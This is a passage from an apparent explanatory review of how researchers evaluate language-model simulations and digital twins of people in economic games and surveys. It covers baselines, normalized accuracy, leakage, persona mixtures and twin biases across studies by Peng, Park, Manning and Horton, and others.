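None of these scores means much alone, so researchers compare simulations with simpler ways of guessing.

| Baseline | What the guess is based on | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Only the range of allowed answers | The simulation does better than chance |
| Sample mean | Other people's choices in the same game | It improves on one guess for everyone |
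| Generic simulation | The model with no information about the person | Information about the person helped |
| Demographic simulation | The model with attributes such as age, gender and party | Information beyond those attributes helped |

Random answers are a very low bar. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, they were already 0.629 accurate.

The sample mean is harder to beat, but the single guess with the lowest MAE is the median, the value with half the choices above it and half below. If 60% of people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, guessing the mean of 0.6 for everyone gives an MAE of 0.48, while guessing that everyone cooperates gives 0.40. Park and colleagues found a real version of Simulation 1 when they trained a model on other participants' answers and gave it only each person's demographics. In all five games, it predicted the same choices for every participant, and its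 MAE was still lower than the sample mean's.

The generic simulation uses the same model and the same question but gets no data about the person, so its answers should be nearly identical for everyone. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between its answers and those of real people, where one might expect zero. Some of their participants saw different versions of a question, and the model could respond to those differences. A small positive correlation may therefore have nothing to do with the data about the person.

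The demographic simulation is a different standard of comparison in each study. Peng and colleagues gave it 14 attributes, including income, religion and employment. Park and colleagues gave it five: age, gender, race, party and political ideology. Party and ideology are close to being attitudes themselves, so Park's baseline may be quite strong on political questions and weak on economic games.

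### Dividing by people's own consistency

Since people do not repeat their own answers perfectly, some researchers divide a simulation's score by the person's retest score:

normalized accuracy = simulation's accuracy / person's test-retest accuracy

A value of 1 means the simulation predicts people as well as their own earlier answers do. But the adjustment raises every score, including those of guesses that use no information about anyone.

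When Park and colleagues asked people the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, two weeks apart, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Guessing the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, or 75% after dividing by 79.5%. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier test of survey-based digital twins that reported 72% accuracy, or 88% after division, but didn't compare the twins to a demographic baseline. From those two figures alone, a reader cannot tell how much the twins' data about each person contributed.

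A better measure is how far the simulation gets from the baseline to the retest score:

share of the gap closed = (simulation − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

On the same survey, a simulation that was right 70% of the time would have a normalized accuracy of 0.88 but would close only 53% of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and people's own consistency.

Division is even more misleading for correlations. Suppose a simulation has a within-game correlation of 0.20, and people's choices correlate with their own later choices at 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.80, but the simulation has reached only 40% of the ceiling for a perfect simulation, which is the square root of 0.25, or 0.50. Dividing that ceiling by 0.25 gives 2, so a score of 1 does not indicate a perfect simulation.

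The normalized score also depends on whether the simulation's correlations are divided by the retest correlations before or after averaging across people. Suppose a simulation has a profile correlation of 0.8 with each of two people, whose correlations with their own retests are 0.9 and 0.4. Dividing for each person and then averaging gives 1.44, while averaging first and then dividing gives 1.23. The person with the less reliable data has more influence on the first figure. In Park and colleagues' personality results, one simulation had a correlation of 0.86 and a normalized score of 1.00, but dividing 0.86 by the average retest correlation of 0.95 gives only 0.91. Dividing person by person would explain such a gap. Their main text now avoids the problem by reporting the raw score next to the retest score.

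MAE cannot be normalized this way, because someone who makes the same choices twice has a retest error of 0, and dividing by 0 is undefined.

### Leakage

A high score means little if there was *leakage*, meaning the simulation already had the answer from the data about the person or from the model's training.

To prevent leakage in the input, researchers test the model on held-out choices, which they don't show it. Removing the exact question may not be enough, because another question can ask the same thing in different words. Park and colleagues built some of their simulations from interviews with the participants and others from survey answers. They compared all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had effectively asked already. With those questions left in, the interview simulation's accuracy would have been 2.9 percentage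 points higher. Leakage is different from inference. For example, if someone mentions in an interview that they live on disability benefits, a model may reasonably conclude that they have no supervisor at work.

Participants gave their interviews and survey answers in the same wave as the answers to be predicted, so a passing mood could affect both. When Park and colleagues scored the simulations against answers from two weeks later, scores fell by 1.6 percentage points for survey simulations, 0.9 for interview simulations and only 0.1 for demographic simulations. Apparently, some of what the interviews and surveys added was true of people only at the time.

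Leakage from training is harder to rule out. The standard economic games were published decades ago, and a model may have learned the usual results. Peng and colleagues tested twins for the default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic published experiment and none in a new version of it. Zhang and Ma used a well-known task in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates of how many African countries there are. Three of the models showed no such pull and gave the correct answer, 54, in 93% to almost 100% of cases.

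Knowing how people usually play would lower a simulation's MAE and raise its profile correlations. It would do little for within-game correlations, because the average is the same for every participant. Those correlations could still rise if the model had learned that certain kinds of people give more, or had been trained on a participant's own answers. The survey records that Peng and colleagues used to build their twins are public and have been downloaded about 15,000 times, so the training data of models trained after their release may include them.

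A researcher can reduce these risks by changing the game, for example by multiplying the transfer in the trust game by 2.5 instead of 3, or by giving the players an unfamiliar task with the same payoffs. The real participants then have to play the new version too, and play it twice if the researcher wants to know how consistently they play it.

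## Simulations built from written personas

The earliest simulations used no data about real participants, so no participant data could leak. The researcher invents a character, describes it in a prompt and has the model play a game as that character many times. An invented character has no real choices to predict, so the researcher compares the whole set of simulated choices with those of a group of people.

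### From a prompt to a distribution

A typical prompt describes a character, explains the rules and specifies the form of the answer. The description of the character can be as short as "You are self-interested but fair", an example from *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025). The rules are often the instructions that human participants read, and the answer is often a single number, so that a program can record it.

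The same prompt can produce different choices on different runs, because the model picks each word at random from the likely candidates. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks the less likely ones. Researchers can therefore get a spread of choices by running one prompt many times or by writing many characters. Some researchers, including Park and colleagues, instead describe a real participant, using demographics or the participant's own words, which lets them check the simulation against that person.

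*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early work. In *Large language models as simulated economic agents*, Horton (2023) gave GPT-3 models dictator games in which the choice could change the total payoff. When it was not assigned a character, the most capable model always chose the largest total. Matching people's choices required a mixture of 52% selfish characters, 32% who cared about the total and 15% who disliked inequality.

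In the same year, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai found that an early GPT model rejected ultimatum game offers below a tenth of the sum and usually accepted offers of half or more, much as people do. *A Turing test of whether AI bots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie, Yuan and Jackson, 2024) found that GPT-4's choices could pass for a person's in most games. But GPT-4 was more generous than people in the trust game and avoided the purely selfish choices that many people made. A model can pass this kind of test by making typical choices, even if it never makes unusual ones.

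### How much the model and the wording matter

Cera Palatsi and colleagues used the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant" instead of a character. They simulated 121 two-player games that Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues had run with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. Players get 10 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* points (5 to 15, depending on the game) and the cooperator gets *S* points (0 to 10). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* is above 10 and *S* is below 5.

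Three small open models played each game 20 times. The researchers compared the models' cooperation rate in each game with the human rate and with the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – | 0.78 |
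| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Llama predicted the human rates better than the equilibrium did, while Qwen played close to the equilibrium. These correlations compare group averages across games, so a simulation can score 0.89 without resembling any individual festival visitor.

Llama's result also depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked for only the letter of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared clearly only after they had Llama reason step by step and used Qwen to discard answers with mathematical or logical errors. They had also reworded the instructions several times, for example to stop the models from treating the games as contests. This tuning makes the match less impressive than one on the first attempt. The researchers have preregistered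 a test of Llama's predictions for games that people haven't yet played, and a match there would be more convincing.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen, along with three other small models, in prisoner's dilemmas lasting 100 rounds. None of the five matched the human cooperation rate. When the game reshuffled partners, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a benchmark, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), in which cooperation varied 48-fold across 25 models.

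The models also disagree about how much money to offer. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, the instructions from an ultimatum experiment in northeast India. That experiment used four stakes, ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and Polachek and colleagues added a fifth of 200,000 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in each condition.

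People had offered 19% on average, after reading instructions that encouraged low offers. The models' averages ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45% for GPT-5.1. Opus 4.1 came closest to people, at 20%, but the share it offered rose and fell as the stakes grew, whereas the share people offered tended to fall. Only five of the ten models generally offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The two games differ only in that an ultimatum offer can be rejected, so the other five models did not respond sensibly to the threat of rejection.

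Polachek and colleagues' prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When they repeated this instruction near the end of the prompt, seven of the ten models offered more. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already been offering far more than people do, so the repetition moved their offers further from human ones. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had earlier changed GPT-4's play by asking it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

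### Reasoning about the other players

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, tested whether simulations need such prompts to reproduce how people enforce norms. They simulated an experiment in which an observer sees someone with $10 share nothing in a trust game. The observer can pay $2 to take $6 away from that person. A new player, the chooser, learns what the observer did, then decides how much money to trust the observer with. In the original experiment, choosers sent more money to observers who had punished, and those observers returned a larger share.

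Cross and colleagues simulated players with GPT-4o. Without personas, every observer punished, leaving no variation to explain. Without a prompt to consider what kind of person their partner was, choosers sent similar amounts to punishers and non-punishers (*p* = 0.57). With both personas and the prompt, choosers sent 22% more to punishers.

This version counted as validated because its effects were statistically significant and in the same direction as the human ones. That criterion tests group differences, so a simulation could meet it even if the amounts were wrong, and the simulated observers did not represent particular participants. Cross and colleagues also added components until the known result appeared, so the match partly results from that search. In a second experiment, on public goods games with gossip and exclusion, they had to add another prompt about long-term strategy to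 reproduce most of the human effects.

Teo's working draft examines whether randomness can replace differences between people. It uses *level-k* reasoning, a theory that describes players by how many steps ahead they think. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player might pick 50 without thinking about the others. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22, and so on. Human guesses average about 37 and cluster around more than one number, because people reason to different depths.

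Teo ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes at five temperatures and varied the framing and other settings. In the guessing game, each model's answers concentrated at one or two points. The largest gave about 44 at every temperature. Raising the temperature generally widened the spread around a model's usual answer but did not produce separate groups of shallow and deep reasoners. Pooling different settings raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human 0.200, but the pooled settings still do not represent individual people.

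In a ten-round public goods game, people reduced their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while simulated contributions rose slightly at every model size. The models seemed to start at one level of cooperation and stay near it. Teo tested only one family of fairly old models, so newer ones might behave differently.

### Fitting personas to one game and testing them on another

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* that many earlier evaluations, including those by Aher and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues (2024), tested well-known games under a particular design. Such tests give less evidence about what happens when the rules change.

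Manning and Horton address this by fitting a mixture of personas to one game and testing it on others. If *P* is the distribution of human choices and *Q*ᵢ is the distribution that persona *i* produces, they look for the weights *w*ᵢ that minimise

*d*(*P*, Σ *w*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ), with every *w*ᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ *w*ᵢ = 1

where *d* is a distance between distributions.

The main example is a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they request, and a player who requests exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20. A level-0 player requests 20, a level-1 player 19 and a level-2 player 18. Most students in the original experiment requested 17 or 18. GPT-4o without a persona requested 19 in 87% of runs.

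The researchers wrote ten personas, most of them describing different depths of reasoning, and fitted the weights to the students' choices. They report the remaining mismatch as the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ *P*(*x*) log[*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

which is 0 for identical distributions and grows large when the simulation rarely makes a choice that people often make. The mixture reduced it from 2.7 to 0.3. In two variants with different payoffs, which had played no part in the fitting, it fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28.

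Manning and Horton also fitted a deliberately silly set of ten agents. Each agent always requested its own fixed number, so weighting the agents by the human frequencies gave a perfect match. When one variant changed the bonus, the share of people requesting 19 rose from 12% to 47%, but the share of agents requesting it stayed at 12%. In both variants, these agents did worse than the model with no persona. Agents can therefore match a population perfectly in one game without any understanding of the game.

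In the largest test, Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random from 883,320 possible ones and had 4,500 people play them. The personas assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o alone did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did. This is strong evidence that the personas help to predict groups in unfamiliar games, but it cannot show that they predict individuals, because each person played only one game. Manning and Horton also apply the approach to games about social preferences by writing numerical weights for self-interest and dislike of inequality into the prompt. These resemble the weights that Bruhin and colleagues estimated for individual students, but Manning and Horton choose theirs to fit a distribution.

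Na and colleagues start from records of real behaviour instead of invented characters. One language model rates a participant's traits from 0 to 10 based on what they did in a game, and another uses those ratings to simulate new players. The researchers find the traits that most improve the simulation, then test them with different participants under different rules. They measure how far the simulated distribution is from the human one and convert that distance to a score, where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is the match expected from another human sample.

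In public goods games, the most useful trait was how sharply someone cuts their contributions after others behave badly, which is close to the conditional reciprocity that the strategy method measures. Profiles containing only this trait scored 65.5, compared with −1.0 for no profile and at most 18.6 for three general collections of personas. Adding every other trait in the record brought no clear benefit, and in a bargaining game it lowered the score from 77.5 to 53.1. A profile that helps in one kind of situation can also do harm in another. Profiles learned from the money-request games scored −68.0 in public goods games, far worse than no profile.

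A good score on pooled choices can hide mistakes about particular games. In the money-request games, the best profile scored 73.5 when the researchers pooled choices across games with the same type of bonus, but the simulation without a profile did better when they compared simulated and human choices game by game. The simulations with profiles produced the right overall mix of requests, but in the wrong games.

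### Why a matching population may contain no matching person

Na and colleagues note that their study does not test predictions of the same person across games. Their main measure, the Wasserstein distance, also cannot show how accurately each person was predicted. For two groups of equal size, it is calculated by sorting both lists of choices from lowest to highest and averaging the gaps between matching positions. The distance is 0 for Ruth's and Omar's swapped twins because a swap does not change the sorted list.

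The festival in Barcelona shows how much a population match can leave open. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues sorted the visitors into five types, four of which follow a simple rule:

| Type | Share of visitors | Cooperates when | In a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | *T* is below 10 | Defects |
| Pessimist | 21% | *S* is above 5 | Defects |
| Envious | 30% | *S* is at least *T* | Defects |
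| Trustful | 17% | Always | Cooperates |
| Undefined | 12% | At random | Either |

If people follow these rules exactly and the undefined type cooperates half the time, 23% of visitors cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (the trustful 17% and half of the undefined 12%). A model that cooperates at random in 23% of runs matches this rate, but it simulates nobody who reliably cooperates or defects, as 88% of the visitors do.

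Using one run of this model to predict each visitor gives the wrong answer about 35% of the time (2 × 0.23 × 0.77). Predicting that everyone defects gets the population rate badly wrong, so it simulates the population worse than the model does, but it is wrong about individuals only 23% of the time.

Matching the averages for more games doesn't solve the problem. Under the same rules, 43% of visitors cooperate when *T* is between 5 and 10 and *S* is below 5, because the optimists now cooperate too. A model that cooperates at random in 43% of these games and 23% of prisoner's dilemmas matches both averages. But it cooperates in both games only 10% of the time, while 20% of visitors do because the trustful ones always cooperate. A twin has to reproduce how one person's choices in different games are related, which separate averages don't show.

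Suppose the simulation has all five types in the right proportions. It would model the population much better, and each simulated player would behave like somebody at the festival. But the researcher still has to decide which simulated player represents which visitor. If the researcher assigns players at random, the types match only about 22% of the time, and the predictions for the prisoner's dilemma are still wrong 35% of the time. Knowing each visitor's type would reduce the error to 6%, all of it from the undefined group. Almost all of the improvement comes from information about the individual, which population data can't supply.

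*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) finds something similar in real data, comparing people and models at rock-paper-scissors. Both choose the three moves about equally often overall, but individual people are more likely than individual models to favour one move. After losing, many models mostly make the same kind of switch, while people's responses vary.

A simulation that matches the population poorly may still capture differences between individuals, because its predictions can be too high for everyone and still rank people correctly.

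### When the distribution is enough

Researchers who use persona simulations can accept all of this and reply that they never needed to match individuals. An economist deciding which of a hundred games to run with real participants, or an official comparing two payment rules, wants to know how many people will cooperate. Cera Palatsi and colleagues chose to study group patterns because simulating individual participants is much harder. On this view, a simulated player doesn't need to resemble a particular person, just as an economic forecast doesn't need to describe a particular household.

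A simulation can plausibly predict one-off decisions by large groups without realistic individuals, and Manning and Horton's 1,500 games show that such predictions can be useful. This is less plausible when the same people interact repeatedly. Whether a group of four keeps contributing can depend on whether one member never contributes or all four occasionally hold back, even if the average first-round contribution is the same. The simulation may then need realistic individuals to get the group right, although they still don't have to match particular people.

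An assistant cannot use this defence, because it acts for one person. If it knows nothing about that person, it can use the distribution to make a first guess. If 71% of people defect whenever the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, it is sensible to predict defection. But that prediction would be wrong every time for a trustful person, and the assistant could discover the error only from information about that person.

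## Simulations built from survey answers

Surveys are a fairly easy way to give a model information about a particular person, because researchers can paste the answers into a prompt. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published a dataset for this purpose, containing the answers of 2,058 US adults to about 500 questions. Peng and colleagues later used it to build their twins.

Toubia and colleagues recruited the participants on Prolific in early 2025. The first three waves had 14 questions on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences, 48 on well-known biases in judgment and 40 on whether the person would buy a product at a given price. A fourth wave, two weeks later, repeated the bias and product questions to measure how consistently people answered. All four waves took almost two and a half hours on average and paid $37. About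 18% of those who completed the first wave dropped out before the end, so the sample may lean towards people who finish what they agree to do.

### Games as input to the twin

Half of the economic-preference questions are about dictator, ultimatum and trust games. Fourteen of these questions record a choice, and three ask people to write down what they were thinking when they chose.

| Role | What people answered | Average |
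|---|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of $5 they would give | 39% |
| Ultimatum proposer | How much of $5 they would offer | 46% |
| Ultimatum responder | Whether they would accept each of six offers | Accepted 80% |
| First mover in the trust game | How much of $5 they would send | 48% |
| Second mover in the trust game | How much they would return from each of five transfers | 41% of the tripled sum |

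The games were hypothetical, so nobody gained or lost money by their answers. Each question began by asking people to suppose that someone had given them $5. The dictator question also included the words "would need to accept your offer", which some participants may have read as giving the other person a veto.

Toubia and colleagues used people's answers to these games only as input for their twins, along with answers to the personality and cognitive questions. The twins then predicted answers to the bias and product questions. Their predictions of people's original answers were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for people's own answers in the fourth wave and 59.2% for random guessing. None of the 17 scored tasks was one of these games, so these results are not evidence about fairness, trust or reciprocity.

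A researcher could run such a test on the same data by removing a person's dictator choice from the prompt and asking the twin to predict it. The researcher would also have to remove the written thoughts, since they might reveal the choice. But the fourth wave did not repeat the games, so the data include no retest to show how well even a perfect twin could do.

The second mover's answers are especially valuable because the strategy method records a response to each possible transfer. But the dataset summarizes them as the average percentage returned, which discards the pattern across transfers. A twin that receives only this average cannot distinguish someone who returns a steady share from someone who returns nothing to a partner who sends little and a lot to one who sends more.

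### Nineteen new studies with the same people

Peng and colleagues invited the participants back between April and June 2025 for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. Each participant's twin ran on GPT-4.1, with that person's survey answers in the prompt. This test was harder than the original. Many of the questions were new, so the model could not have learned their usual results. The survey answers were also weeks or months old, so a passing mood was unlikely to affect both those answers and the new ones.

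The studies produced 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of survey answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, a statistically insignificant gain (*p* = 0.37). The answers did help the twins rank people, although the correlation remained weak.

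Such weak correlations could never have raised accuracy much. If a prediction has a correlation of *r* with people's answers, and a researcher corrects its average and spread as well as possible, the remaining squared error is

(1 − *r*²) × variance of people's answers

A correlation of *r* = 0.145 leaves about 98% of the variance unexplained, and *r* = 0.197 leaves about 96%, so the typical error would shrink by only about 1% between the two. Twins can become noticeably better at ranking people by generosity while their predictions for any one person hardly improve.

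Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the survey data. None did significantly better than ordinary GPT-4.1, which reached a correlation of 0.232 at temperature 0. Newer models may do better, but another comparison suggests that part of the problem is the survey.

They also trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on the same survey records. Unlike the twins, it also learned from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even after training on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that these 500 questions contain limited information about how someone will answer an unrelated one, although training on more people might raise the correlation, because 650 is a small sample when each person has given hundreds of answers.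 Zhang and Ma's survey-based twins had similarly low correlations on most of their decision tasks.

The comparison also gives a rough measure of how much human data the twins can replace. They ranked people about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 participants, and were about as accurate as XGBoost trained on 75. Using them could save a researcher some money, but they replace far fewer participants if the researcher only wants an average. The twins' averages differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from averaging the answers of eight people.

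People's inconsistency must explain some of the weak correlation, but we don't know how much because Peng and colleagues give no retest figures for the new outcomes. If people's answers correlated with their own later answers at 0.50, a perfect twin would reach a correlation of about 0.71, and these twins would have reached 28% of that. Inconsistency could fully explain the weak correlation only if the retest correlation were about 0.04, which is hard to believe for questions about people's own preferences.

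### Fairness, trust and punishment

Several of the 19 studies included questions about fairness, trust or how to judge people who behave badly, but none centred on a dictator, ultimatum or trust game. Peng and colleagues also ran a regression to see which kinds of outcome the twins predicted best. Correlations were higher for outcomes about conflict, personality, judging other people, and pro-social matters such as altruism and cooperation. They were significantly lower where one answer was clearly more socially desirable, and the twins seemed more likely than people to give it.

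These two results suggest opposite predictions for economic games, because giving money to a stranger is both pro-social and what most people would like to be seen doing. The regression estimates the effect of each feature with the others held fixed, so we can't tell from it whether twins would rank people's gifts better or worse than they rank other answers. The pro-social outcomes were also mostly things people can say without giving anything up, such as whether they would pay higher taxes to improve healthcare for everyone.

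Two studies asked directly about fairness. In one, on fees and surcharges, the twins' ratings were close to people's on average but varied less. The twins also overstated liberal participants' support for regulating prices. In the other, people and twins both judged advertising aimed at particular demographic groups to be less fair than broad advertising, and gave similar average ratings. These are good results for a market researcher, but they concern a company's conduct, and the respondents had nothing at stake. Two people may both think a surcharge is unfair, yet one may pay it without complaint while the other switches suppliers at a loss.

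A study of attitudes to redistribution found that twins were more likely than the people they were modelled on to say that people are fair and can be trusted. The twins were also more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, but more likely to agree that people should take care of themselves, so their answers were not consistently further to the political left. Twins could also give nearly identical answers, with almost 100% reporting that their father had only finished high school.

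People gave lower ratings to someone who had donated to both political parties, especially if the motive seemed to be self-interest, such as gaining access to politicians. The twins' ratings were less punitive and sometimes favourable. This matters for predicting retaliation. Peysakhovich and colleagues found that retaliation was unrelated to cooperation, so a twin could estimate someone's generosity well and still underestimate how readily they would retaliate.

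Another study tested a situation closer to a broken promise. Some participants imagined working on a team project, while others also imagined a tight deadline and a teammate who hadn't delivered on time. Everyone rated how confident they were about managing conflict and how much they trusted the team, on scales from 1 to 7. Adding the deadline and the late teammate shifted people's combined ratings by 0.44 points and the twins' by 0.10, but the twins' shift was not statistically significant.

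Imagining a sharp pain in the foot instead of a headache changed the twins' ratings by 0.57 points and people's by only 0.12. The twins' weaker response to the late teammate may therefore be specific to conflict, or even to that scenario. If their response is also weaker in games, a twin might predict what its person gives to a stranger but underestimate how much less that person would give after a slight.

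### The pull of the base model and of demographics

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation, meaning that twins stay too close to the model's usual answer.
- Stereotyping, meaning that they rely too much on demographics.
- Representation bias, meaning that they are less accurate for some groups of people.
- Ideological bias, such as a more favourable view of technology or of other people.
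- Hyper-rationality, meaning that they know more and reason better than the people they simulate.

The evidence for the first two comes from comparing average distances between answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full-survey twins' answers were 0.252 away from those of their own humans, but only 0.175 away from those of the generic simulation, which had no information about anyone, and 0.132 away from those of twins built from demographics alone.

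Peng and colleagues explain this by treating the model's usual answer as a starting estimate that the survey answers only partly revise. Suppose that with no information about Omar, the model gives $2.50 in the $5 dictator game, and that Omar's survey answers suggest he would give nothing. If the twin moves only 30% of the way towards that evidence, it gives $1.75, which is a change in the right direction but still much closer to the model's usual amount than to Omar's. In a study of online privacy, the twins stayed entirely at the model's usual answer in three of the six conditions, where every twin gave the lowest possible rating, 1, while people's averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.7.

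The comparison with people probably makes the pull look stronger than it is. People's answers vary from day to day, so even a twin that captured everyone's stable tendencies would differ somewhat from their answers. The twins and the generic simulation are closer together partly because they come from the same model and share its response patterns. The comparison between 0.132 and 0.175 is cleaner because it involves only model answers. It shows that adding 14 demographic attributes moves the generic simulation's answers part of the way toward the full twin's. But the remaining survey answers must add useful information, because including them raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197.

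The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. For predicting individuals, some of this narrowing is right, and the squared-error formula used earlier to compare scores shows how much. For a fixed correlation, predictions have the smallest error when

SD(*s*) = *r* × SD(*x*)

Twins whose answers correlate at 0.20 with those of the people they simulate should vary only a fifth as much as those people do, because weak evidence about someone justifies only a small departure from the average.

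A twin with little information about Omar should predict what people like him usually do, but its predictions shrink towards what the model usually does instead. If the model is more generous than people are, the twin's predictions will be too generous. A developer could correct this kind of shift with data from other people.

Representation bias is a different problem for an assistant because it may affect users unequally. The twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A single accuracy figure for a product could hide lower accuracy for its lower-income users.

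The last two distortions might partly cancel in a game, or one might outweigh the other. Toubia and colleagues had already seen signs of hyper-rationality in a guessing task, where the twins always chose the strategy with the best odds but people did so only about 30% of the time. In a dictator game, a twin that leaned towards the textbook answer would keep the money, while one that leaned towards the admirable answer would give it away. The survey studies alone can't show which would happen.

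### Why a German panel produced a higher correlation

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report a much higher correlation of 0.59. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984, and built twins of 500 participants from up to 766 answers each. Three open models predicted the answers to 183 held-out questions. The researchers varied the model, the amount of information, its format and whether the model reasoned before answering.

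Qwen 3 had the highest correlation when it received all the answers as a dialogue and reasoned first. Every combination that used the full record had a correlation of at least 0.44, which suggests that the high correlation was not just a result of picking the best of 60 combinations. The personal data also made a large difference, since the best combination with only basic demographics reached 0.30.

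Most of the difference from Peng and colleagues' 0.20 probably comes from what the twins had to predict. The German targets came from questionnaires and records about people's circumstances, not from economic games. Two-thirds were about migration and integration, housing, employment, or income and social security. Attitudes, values and personality, where one would expect questions about trust or reciprocity, made up 3.8%, or about seven questions, which is too few to determine the result.

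Kinzinger and Hartmann also chose which questions to hold out by randomly splitting one pool, after removing near-duplicates. The prompt could therefore include many questions about the same job as a held-out question. Both sets of answers came from 2023, so people's circumstances had little time to change. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about new topics at a later date. Predicting someone's income from their occupation and working hours is a different task from predicting how they would treat a stranger who had let them down.

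The participants may also have differed more from one another, because the researchers kept the panel's migrant and refugee samples. Correlations tend to rise when people differ more on what is being measured. In the best configuration, demographics alone gave a correlation of about 0.30, twice the figure in Peng and colleagues' studies, which suggests that the German targets were easier to predict.

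Even so, the German result is good evidence that a model can use hundreds of answers when they are relevant. Across all the combinations, going from basic demographics to the full record raised the correlation by 0.22 on average, with the last quarter of the answers adding less than 0.01. Kinzinger and Hartmann had ranked the questions by how evenly people's answers spread over the options, expecting those with the most even spread to distinguish people best, but randomly chosen questions worked equally well.

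They did not test whether choosing questions relevant to the target helps. For economic games, this seems more promising than adding more questions about housing or work. In Na and colleagues' simulations of public goods games, a single relevant trait helped more than general collections of personas did. Na and colleagues tested groups, so we don't yet know whether a few well-chosen answers would do the same for individuals.

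### Saying that people can be trusted, and trusting them

Some twins answered that people can be trusted, which is a belief about people in general. Making a trusting choice means risking something with a particular person. The trust game shows why someone's choices can differ from their stated beliefs, even when they state those beliefs honestly.

Suppose a first mover cares only about money and doesn't mind risk. If they expect the second mover to return a fraction *q* of the tripled transfer, each dollar they send brings back 3*q* dollars on average, so sending pays if

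3*q* > 1, or *q* > 1/3

Someone who expects 30% back sends nothing, while someone who expects 40% or 80% sends all $5. The choice depends on whether the expected return is above a threshold, and expecting more than that doesn't change the amount sent. Generosity lowers a person's threshold, and dislike of risk raises it. A survey answer about trust can't be used to work out the threshold, even if it measures the person's belief well.

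Survey items can also blur the two roles in the game. Participants in *Twin-2K-500* rated values including trust, which the questionnaire defined as being true to one's word and assuming good in others. Being true to one's word describes a good second mover, while assuming good in others describes a willing first mover. Someone who always repays but never lends could reasonably give trust a high or middling rating.

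Reciprocity has a similar problem. The true-or-false item "I sometimes try to get even rather than forgive and forget" belongs to a scale designed to detect people who describe themselves too favourably, and "false" counts as the flattering answer. So a person who answers "false" may be forgiving, or may want to appear so. In the same data, scores on this scale correlated at 0.45 with agreeableness, a trait whose items include being trusting, forgiving and cooperative. If such answers are taken at face value when building a twin, it may learn how the person likes to be seen.

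The hypothetical games in the survey are closer to behaviour because respondents must choose between amounts, but they still only report what people say they would do. Second movers said they would return 41% of the tripled sum, which would give a first mover about $1.22 for each dollar sent. In Berg and colleagues' original experiment, which used real money, first movers got back about 90 cents per dollar. The samples and rules differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much people overstated their generosity. But it is consistent with Forsythe and colleagues' finding that dictators give less when the money is real.

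This gap between what people say and what they choose when money is at stake may help explain a result from Park and colleagues' study, in which giving the model survey answers or interviews improved its predictions of attitudes and personality but not of choices in economic games. Other possible explanations are that the games are noisier or that the surveys asked about the wrong things.

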